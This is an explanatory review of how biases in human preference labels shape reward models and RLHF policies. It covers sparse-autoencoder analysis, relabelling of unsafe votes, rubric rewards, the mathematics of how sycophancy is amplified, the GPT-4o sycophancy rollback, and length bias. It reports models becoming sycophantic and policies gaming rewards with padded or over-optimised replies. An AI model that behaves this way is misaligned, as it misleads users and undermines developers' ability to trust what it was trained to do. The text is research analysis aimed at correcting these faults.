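*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looks for cases where a reward model with about 7 billion parameters rewards the wrong things. The model was trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can name. Removing a feature and scoring the reply again shows how much that feature contributed to the score.

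One feature responded to "I don't know", and removing that feature raised the score of one chosen reply from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features responded to parts of web addresses. A made-up address scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Saying that the user was right and the model was wrong raised the score of answers to simple factual questions.

A reader of that work counted how often such phrases appeared in the training pairs. "https://" appeared only in the rejected reply in 940 pairs and only in the chosen reply in 199, which on its own corresponds to a gap of 1.55 against web addresses. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165, a gap of 0.33. Language models of that period often invented references, so annotators may have been rejecting false addresses rather than addresses in general, but the labels would be the same either way.

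This was an old and weak reward model, and the test prompts were under 100 tokens long. Removing the features often eliminated only part of the difference in score, so they don't fully explain the model's scores. Some of the odd scores may also have occurred because the test replies were unlike anything in the training data.

### Finding what the labels favour

A developer can test for a bias by counting, but only after suspecting it. In work presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Movva and colleagues set out to find the features without listing candidates first. Because they distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones, they identify how the two replies in each pair differ before they look at the labels.

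Movva and colleagues convert each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one reply's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with about four active in any pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a phrase such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep a description as a measurable preference only if it matches the feature's values significantly better than chance.

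To find the expressed preferences, they estimate how each feature z predicts the label:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, which they include because annotators often favour longer replies. They report the result as the change in a reply's predicted win rate when it has the feature, with length held constant.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, including PRISM, Community Alignment and LMArena, which contains votes from a public website where visitors compare two chatbots. Two others, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, focus partly or wholly on safety. The last two are a collection of Reddit votes and the mixture of preference data used to train an open model called Tulu 3. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so the results concern questions on which annotators can reasonably disagree.

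The features predict labels less well than an ordinary reward model does, but they capture much of the same signal. Measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features averaged 0.672 across five of the datasets, and a reward model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, where the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789. A short list of named features therefore explains little about why most HH-RLHF replies won.

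Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down the reasons for their choices. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, at least one of the pair's active features matched the stated reason, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features.

Movva and colleagues warn that the features are correlational, so a feature that predicts the label may not be what the annotator cared about. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that annotators probably disliked irrelevant advice rather than sustainability itself. When one user asked for elegant clothes for a formal event, the rejected reply recommended renting an outfit to protect the environment. A reward model could still learn to lower the score of any reply that mentions sustainability,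 even an answer to a question about recycling, because it can learn a feature that predicts preferences without causing them.

### Conflicting preferences about refusals

The datasets also disagree about whether a model should refuse a request.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual content | −14 points |
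| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 points |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that breaks content guidelines | +10 points |

A change of −31 points means a refusing reply wins roughly 35% of comparisons with an equally long reply that doesn't refuse. When Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs with the highest values of this feature, they found refusals of toxic requests paired with replies that complied. Voters nearly always chose the reply that complied.

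The conflict may come partly from differences in the prompts. Many of the LMArena examples are requests for sexual or crude fiction, while the HH-RLHF feature concerns violence and crime, so one person could vote with the majority in both datasets. Each autoencoder also learned its features from a single dataset, and the label "refuses" may cover different replies in each one.

Developers often combine such datasets. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 LMArena pairs in which 80% of voters chose compliance over refusal with 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs in which 60% of annotators chose refusal. Compliance wins 60% of the pooled comparisons. A network that can't distinguish the two sources will learn a score gap of 0.41 in favour of compliance, which depends as much on the relative sizes of the datasets as on people's preferences. If the network can distinguish them, perhaps from the style of the prompts,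 it may learn to score refusal higher in one style of conversation and compliance higher in another.

### Relabelling the unsafe votes

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to correct the LMArena data. They ranked the pairs by the strength of the feature and swapped the chosen and rejected replies in up to 1,000 of them. They then trained a reward model on the corrected data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons with known best answers. Random guessing would score 25% on its safety questions.

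The reward model trained on the original votes had an accuracy of 8.9% on safety questions, far below guessing, so it had learned to score unsafe replies higher than safe ones. Swapping 1,000 labels raised its accuracy to 46.2%. Its accuracy on the other questions, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

Because only the labels changed, this is causal evidence that those labels made the reward model favour unsafe replies. Movva and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the corrected scores, so this isn't yet evidence about how a chatbot would behave. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Swapping a label replaces the voter's judgement with the developer's, which makes sense on Coyne's extension account but not if the developer wanted to learn what the public prefers.

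The same 1,000 labels also affect public rankings of chatbots. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's Elo ratings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, overtaking Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Rating each attribute separately

A developer can ask annotators about each quality directly instead of inferring their reasons from their choices. In HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, annotators rate every reply from one to five for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can learn to predict these ratings by minimising the squared error. A false but well-organised reply can then have a low target for correctness and a high one for coherence.

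Wang and colleagues collected a preference for each of the same pairs, with its strength and a written reason, which let them compare different kinds of label on the same prompts and replies. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model and tested them on the original RewardBench, which has 2,985 comparisons.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
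| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences multiplied by strength | 93.7 |
| Preferences, written out as a choice | 90.0 |
| Preferences, written out with the annotators' reasons | 88.1 |

Multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference makes a "much better" pair count as much as three "slightly better" ones. Further adjusting the model trained on both ratings and preferences raised its score to 94.1.

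Five ratings did slightly worse than one, and asking the model to write out reasons lowered its accuracy. So extra detail about why a reply won didn't help much on this benchmark. But the benchmark measures how often the reward model picks the better reply, not whether it does so for the right reason. A separate score for verbosity is still useful to a developer who wants to stop rewarding it.

Ratings and comparisons also contain different information. Annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of pairs whose replies had equal helpfulness ratings. The five-point rating scale was too coarse to show the difference.

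Careful annotation may matter more than the form of the label. Wang and colleagues report that earlier models trained on HH-RLHF and two other datasets scored no more than 60% on RewardBench's hardest chat comparisons, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. In their own preference data, agreement rose from a moderate weighted kappa of 0.49 to 0.88 after they discarded outlying answers and pairs without a clear winner. Much of that rise is automatic because they removed the disagreements, which also meant the model learned nothing from the cases where people disagreed.

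Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, object that rating several attributes costs more and that a score for "helpfulness" can be as hard to explain as a single overall score. They train on ordinary preference pairs but build a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so the score is a weighted sum of features whose weights a developer can change individually. When they adjusted safety-related features, scores shifted as intended on the targeted data and changed little elsewhere.

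### Rewards built from written rubrics

Developers can also choose the features in advance. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as whether a reply overstates its certainty, and uses the 89 relevant to its experiments. A language model grades each reply on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades.

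Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights to rankings made by language models that followed the constitution. When Gemma 3 12B did the ranking, the weight for sycophancy was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for a second model and negative for a third. In an ordinary reward model, this preference would have been hidden among billions of parameters. Here they could see it and replace it with a penalty.

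They used the reward with the penalty included to pick the best of several replies to each training prompt, then ran supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies. To test the penalty, they asked the models to rate a text after the user said they liked or disliked it. A stronger penalty made the ratings depend much less on the user's opinion, even for kinds of text that weren't in the training data. The user's opinion still had some effect, partly because the grader makes mistakes.

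A developer can also fix the sign of each weight before fitting, so that the score can't penalise desirable behaviours or reward undesirable ones. Suppose annotators choose the sycophantic reply in 60% of pairs that are otherwise equal. An unconstrained fit gives sycophancy a weight of 0.41, but if the weight can't be positive, the best fit is 0. Results were similar with and without the constraint, so the experiments don't show that it adds much once a developer has corrected the visible faults.

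In another test, models recommended one of two jobs to a person, and Gaebler and colleagues deliberately flipped a growing share of the preference labels to favour the job that matched a gender stereotype. As that share grew, policies trained with ordinary reward models recommended stereotyped jobs more often, and stereotyped films too. Policies trained with rubric rewards changed little, with or without constrained signs. The rubric includes a criterion for treating similar men and women differently, but none for which of them benefits, so the rubric-based reward model had no direct way to learn the stereotype.

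This protection depends on the criteria. A stereotype could still enter through a criterion that correlates with it, and training can exploit a behaviour that no criterion covers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect training towards other features that correlate with quality. It cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues on rubric rewards, where criteria that check whether something is present carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer replies satisfied more of these criteria, so replies grew longer even though no annotator had compared the replies. Gaebler and colleagues selected from fixed sets of replies, which limits how far a model can exploit such gaps. They leave stronger optimisation to future work.

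Their approach also gives up some accuracy in predicting labels, which may be an advantage. Oprea and Bâra did the opposite, adding reply length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt as inputs to reward models for HH-RLHF. This raised the AUC from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. But if annotators favour long replies for bad reasons, a model that uses length will predict their choices better and judge quality worse.

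### Tracing a bias to individual labels

Rubrics change the reward without changing the labels. To find the labels responsible for a bias, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate what would happen if one training pair counted slightly more. The developer first collects a validation set, a small group of pairs with trusted labels. The influence of training pair i is

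Iᵢ = −∇L(validation)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on that pair, L is the loss on the validation set, and H describes how the training loss curves as the parameters change. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted labels.

The two-feature reward model shows what the method can find. For simplicity, this example leaves out H and starts both weights at zero. The validation set has one pair, in which a correct paragraph is preferred to a false list.

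| Training pair | Influence |
|---|---|
| False list chosen over correct paragraph | +0.5 |
| Correct paragraph chosen over false list | −0.5 |
| Correct list chosen over false paragraph | 0 |

The method flags the label that favours lists over correctness. It doesn't flag the last pair, whose label is right. In the earlier example, lists got undeserved credit because the dataset contained only pairs like that one and lacked other kinds of comparison.

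For a large model, H is too big to compute, so Min and colleagues approximate it. They also compress each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which makes it practical to search a whole dataset.

They tested the method on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In one experiment they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer replies, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. Their validation sets had 2,629 pairs with concise winners and 171 with winners that were helpful but not sycophantic. Influence scores identified the flipped labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier-detection methods.

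Min and colleagues then applied the method to the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs mislabelled. They didn't fault the other 53, so flipping all 100 labels automatically would introduce more errors than it removed.

The developer has to suspect a particular bias before building a validation set for it. Movva and colleagues' method can suggest which bias to look for, and influence scores can then identify labels for people to check. If the people who label the validation set share the annotators' bias, the search will treat the biased labels as correct.

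## How optimisation enlarges a small bias, shown on agreement with users

A reward model can match its annotators' preferences exactly and still produce a policy far more one-sided than the annotators were. Researchers have studied this effect closely in sycophancy.

### Evidence in the labels

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether annotators reward agreement, using 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and whether they matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the annotator's choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

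Sharma and colleagues found that, with everything else equal, no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. The 60–40 split in the Great Wall example is therefore somewhat more lopsided than anything they found for one feature. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also helped a reply win.

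They also tested 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between a reply that corrected the misconception with an explanation and one that argued persuasively for it. The workers hadn't written the prompts and couldn't look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. For the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. The false reply scored higher than a bare correction without an explanation for 95% of all misconceptions, though its greater detail could explain part of that. These figures apply to unusually persuasive false replies, because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

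*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) later found a narrower preference when it examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Annotators seem to have liked comforting replies without particularly liking replies that accepted a doubtful premise.

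### Why a small gap grows

RLHF maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. Writing κ = 1/β for the optimisation pressure, the best possible policy is

π_κ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(κ r(x, y)) / Z

where π₀ is the base policy and Z is the average of e^(κr) over its replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, one can rewrite the objective for any policy π as

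(1/κ) log Z − (1/κ) KL(π ‖ π_κ)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π_κ and positive otherwise, so π_κ is the only optimal policy. Repeated rounds of filtering multiply probabilities in the same way.

In the Great Wall example, a 60–40 split among annotators gives the agreeing reply a score 0.41 higher than the correction. If all agreeing replies share one score and all correcting replies share another, 0.41 lower, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41κ), which is 1.5^κ.

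| Agreeing replies in the base policy | κ = 1 | κ = 5 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

A policy that starts out agreeing with the user 50% of the time reproduces the annotators' split at κ = 1. At κ = 10, which corresponds to the β of 0.1 in the earlier DPO examples, it agrees 98% of the time, although four in ten annotators chose the correction. A 56–44 split, close to the largest effect in Sharma and colleagues' regression, would still produce 92% agreement. These values are for the exact optimum, which a real training run may not reach.

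### When replies have different scores

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the general case, in which replies of the same kind can have different scores. Let A be 1 for a reply that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The change in the rate of agreement is then

Cov(A, e^(κr)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the base policy's replies. Agreement becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing replies tend to have larger weights e^(κr). If a share p of the base policy's replies agree, the formula becomes

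p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing replies and m₀ that of the correcting ones. For the top left cell of the table, m₁ is 1.5, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.25, which gives a change of 0.25 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.10.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when the base policy nearly always gives the same kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy will barely change if it is confident whatever the user believes. The bottom row of the table supports this at κ = 1, where agreement rises by half a percentage point. But agreement in the same row reaches 37% at κ = 10, because the difference between m₁ and m₀ grows exponentially with κ while p(1 − p) stays fixed.

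A model can also be confident of a fact and still switch its answer when the user disagrees. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions and then replied to correct answers with "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option. The fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2 switched on all of the fifth of answers they had been most confident in, while Qwen2.5 Instruct switched on only about a quarter of its most confident answers. p depends on how often the base policy agrees after the user has given an opinion, and the policy's confidence beforehand may not predict this.

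Under weak pressure, the change in agreement is approximately κ p(1 − p) times the gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting replies, so its direction depends on which average is higher. Under stronger pressure, the highest-scoring replies matter most. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and one in ten, perhaps the clearest, scores 2. Agreeing replies have the higher average, 1 against 0.2. Starting from 50%, agreement rises to 62% at κ = 1 but falls to 6% at κ = 5, because the policy shifts towards the few corrections that score 2. In the same way, a few very high-scoring agreeing replies can make a policy more sycophantic even if the reward model favours correction on average.

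### Why winning most comparisons isn't enough

To connect the average gap to labels, Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic over mixed pairs, meaning pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply. If P is the probability that annotators choose the agreeing reply, the statistic is

B = average over mixed pairs of log [P / (1 − P)]

When annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, B equals the average score gap.

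Agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still get a lower average score than corrections, because B averages log-odds rather than win rates. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat any correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth contain dangerous advice and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the ordinary replies and −4.60 for the dangerous ones, so B is −0.09, and weak optimisation would make agreement slightly less common.

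In this example the protection disappears once κ exceeds about 0.1. Agreement then rises again, and at κ = 1 it goes from 50% to 57%. Training removes most of the dangerous replies and leaves the ordinary agreeing ones, which still score above the corrections.

Annotators may also choose in ways that no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four replies in which B is 0.32, but the best-fitting scores are on average 0.07 lower for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. They prove that agreeing replies must score higher on average if B exceeds a bound that grows with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

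Some annotators favour agreement because they share the user's mistaken belief. This should happen most often when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, as when users rate a reply thumbs up or down. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but don't test, that labels from the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent annotators.

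### Measuring the gap in reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took prompts from Sharma and colleagues' test set in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored the replies. They had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons.

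Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so correcting replies scored higher on most. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest. The two instructions may also have changed the tone of the replies, so part of the gap in scores could reflect a preference for an encouraging style. At least one prompt, which asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, contained no misconception.

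They next tested whether the gap predicts the effect of best-of-N, which draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. The formula for this method is similar to the one for RLHF. The change in agreement is

N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base policy's replies that score no higher than the reply in question. Only the ranking matters. If every agreeing reply scores above every correction and half the replies agree, best-of-4 returns an agreeing reply 94% of the time, whether the gap is 0.41 or 0.01.

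When a separate SFT model wrote the candidates, agreement became more common as N grew on prompts with a positive gap and less common on prompts with a negative gap. The direction is less surprising because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners, but the measurement still carried over to replies that another model wrote without special instructions. Training this SFT model with PPO also made it agree with users more often. The experiment tests how scores affect behaviour, but it doesn't measure B in the annotators' own choices.

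### Does preference training make models more sycophantic?

Optimisation has had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy increased in Claude 2 during reinforcement learning (RL). The model's feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked the text, and the model more often repeated a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. But when they used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling from an earlier Claude model, the replies were less likely to repeat mistakes or accept wrong answers. The replies became even less sycophantic when they added a user's request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the reward model scored. They also found sycophancy before RL began, and took this as a sign that pre-training and SFT contribute to it.

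Two studies of open models support that view. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on successive checkpoints of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

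Yao and colleagues studied 13 checkpoints and found that two kinds of agreement with users arise at different stages of training. Every base model they tested already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Base models mostly did not abandon a correct answer when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but this behaviour appeared after fine-tuning. In Tülu 3 it was strongest after SFT, and DPO then reduced it, whereas in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage.

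These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' formula, which starts from the policy that enters preference training, usually the SFT model. Optimisation changes how sycophantic that policy is, and can make it less sycophantic if corrections score higher than agreement.

Results from Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 provide less evidence about human labels. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that a GPT model picked the winners in Tülu 3's preference pairs and in about half of OLMo 3's. For most of the rest, the developers always chose a large model's reply over a small model's. OLMo 3 dropped correct answers under pressure 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Training on only the pairs of large-model and small-model replies gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected replies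 in those pairs gave 0.6%. Reversing preference labels can therefore change sycophancy a great deal, even when no person has expressed a liking for agreement.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward. They require that training must not make the policy agree with false beliefs more often than the base policy does. Among all policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. It is the policy that results from replacing the reward with

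r − λA

on prompts with a false belief, where

λ = max(0, (1/κ) log(m₁/m₀))

In the Great Wall example, m₁/m₀ is e^(0.41κ), so λ is 0.41 at any pressure and agreement stays at 50%. If the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and the penalty has no effect. The penalty only stops agreement from growing, so if the base policy agrees with half of all false claims, the trained policy will too.

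Shapira and colleagues suggest a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs, because calculating one for every prompt would take too much computation. The developer also needs a program that detects agreement and a way of knowing that the user is wrong, because penalising agreement with a correct user would make the model contrary. They warn that any practical detector will make mistakes that training can exploit. They proved their result mathematically and didn't train a model with the penalty.

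Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a related idea in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic replies from a reward model's internal activity. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward, weighted so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward.

To test the penalised reward, Papadatos and Freedman asked a chat model for feedback on 300 poems, telling it that the user liked or disliked each one. For every request they drew up to 32 replies and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the user's opinion influenced the feedback more under the original reward and less under the penalised one. This supports penalising sycophancy in general, but not the exact size of penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive. The test covered opinions about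 poems rather than false beliefs, and used best-of-N rather than RL. Papadatos and Freedman left measuring any loss in general performance to later work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added thumbs ratings to the reward signals in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and the model's memory of past chats.

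Before the release, OpenAI's usual tests of behaviour generally looked good. A small share of users tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they started a full return to the previous version, which took about a day.

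OpenAI can establish these events from its own records, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. In what it calls an early assessment, the company says it believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from earlier that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports a training run with the thumbs signal removed, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

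The proposed mechanism is plausible because a modest change in weights can reverse which behaviour earns the higher combined reward. In an invented example, the primary signal scores corrections 0.5 above agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 1 above corrections. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, correction scores 0.2 higher in total, and at κ = 10 a policy that starts at 50% agreement falls to 12%. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, agreement scores 0.1 higher, and the same policy rises to 73%.

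The mechanism would also help explain the favourable A/B test. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn approval should do well on them. Such a test can show whether users like a model's replies, but not whether the model agrees with users too readily.

### Comparison with reward over-optimisation

A policy can also earn a high score that its annotators wouldn't endorse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell, because the policies had found replies that the smaller models overrated. More recently, policies trained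 with rubric rewards have exploited a gap in the reward by writing longer replies.

In over-optimisation, the reward model's scores stop tracking the labels. Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model fitted to unlimited data, so its scores do track the labels, yet the policy still becomes more sycophantic. A developer could distinguish over-optimisation from bias in the labels by showing the optimised replies to fresh annotators. If the replies exploit errors in the reward model, the annotators will rate them poorly, and adding their labels to the training data will help repair the model. If the annotators lean towards agreement, they will approve of the replies, as the users in OpenAI's A/B test did, and more such labels will reproduce the bias. Both faults can occur in one run, since a reward model that slightly favours agreement may also overrate particular ways of agreeing.

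## Biases in length, formatting, confidence, wording and variety

People blame preference labels for several habits of chat models besides agreeing with users. The models tend to write long answers, fill them with lists and bold text, sound more confident than they should, overuse words such as "delve", and give much the same reply each time. To trace a habit to labels, researchers have to show that annotators favour the feature and that the model shows more of it after training on their labels. Even then the two could have separate causes, so the strongest evidence comes from changing the labels and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

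### Length

Annotators tend to choose the longer reply. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that in about 50,000 votes from the LMArena website, winning replies averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 identified annotators compared replies, shows the same tendency. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) defines a reply as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its rival. The long reply won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). Longer replies often contain more information, so this figure reflects a preference for substance as well as length.

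In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of preferences, and replies grew longer each time. The average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to questions. It rose from 203 to 257 on Stack, which was labelled using votes on a technical forum, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, which was labelled automatically.

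"A Long Way to Go" measured how much of the gain in reward came from length alone by sorting replies into bands of 20 tokens and comparing rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, improvement within the bands made up only 2% of the total gain, and nearly all the rest came from replies getting longer. The share within bands was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit.

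Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|

If the target length L is 156 tokens, a 78-token reply scores 0.5 and a 156-token reply scores 1, regardless of content. Simulated annotators (language models prompted to judge as people would) preferred the WebGPT policy trained on this score to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward.

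The judges' preference for length can't fully explain this result. The policy trained on the formula wrote only 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the other policy. Choosing the longest of eight SFT replies gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty caused the difference. Padding and repetition are unlikely under the base policy, so a model kept close to that policy may lengthen its replies by adding description instead. Without the penalty, the formula-trained policy's win rate fell to 53%.

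Balancing the WebGPT preference pairs so that longer replies no longer had an advantage changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy on held-out labels fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. Adding artificial pairs to the training data worked better on WebGPT, reducing the correlation to 0.35 with an accuracy of 62.5%.

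Another approach is to correct the reward model's scores after training. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-examines a published method of this kind on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models scored longer replies lower after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. RL and best-of-N compare replies to the same prompt, so the policy is affected by the within-prompt correlation, which the overall figure does not show.

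BA-DPO, the method of Ferrara and colleagues, keeps the labels but changes how much each one counts. Its loss for a pair is

−log σ(u + θd)

where u is the quantity inside the ordinary DPO loss. The value of d is 1 if the chosen reply is the long one, −1 if the rejected reply is, and 0 if neither is. The number θ estimates how much annotators favour length, and the method learns it along with the model. It settled near 0.8 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. At u = 0, a pair that a long reply won then has a weight of 0.31 in the update, a pair that a short reply won has 0.69, and a pair of similar lengths has 0.5. A win against the bias therefore counts more than twice as much as a win in line with it.

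Ferrara and colleagues compared BA-DPO with two older corrections for length, R-DPO and SamPO. They also ran BA-DPO separately to target Markdown formatting bias. In the table, a "gap" is how much better the policy's implicit reward predicts held-out labels on pairs that differ in the relevant feature (length or formatting) than on other pairs. A positive gap means the policy has learned to favour the feature, and a negative gap means the correction went too far.

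| 0.5-billion-parameter model | Average tokens | Length gap | Replies with Markdown | Formatting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 289 | – | 58% | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 62% | 0.07 |
| BA-DPO (one run per bias) | 341 | 0.02 | 59% | 0.00 |
| R-DPO, reduced strength | 311 | −0.04 | 63% | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 64% | 0.05 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening, and did so again in a model with 8 billion parameters. The remaining half may not be a fault, because longer answers are sometimes better. R-DPO removed more, but it introduced a bias towards short replies. At its published strength, it cut answers to 138 tokens and raised the share with Markdown to 70%. SamPO left most of the formatting gap in place and, in this test, didn't shorten the answers.

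A developer can't tell from the labels how much lengthening to remove. If all annotators give long replies the same undeserved bonus, their votes look exactly as they would if long replies deserved it. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for any feature that annotators share a preference for. Their method treats the whole shared bonus as bias by default, but a developer can set a different target.

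### Formatting

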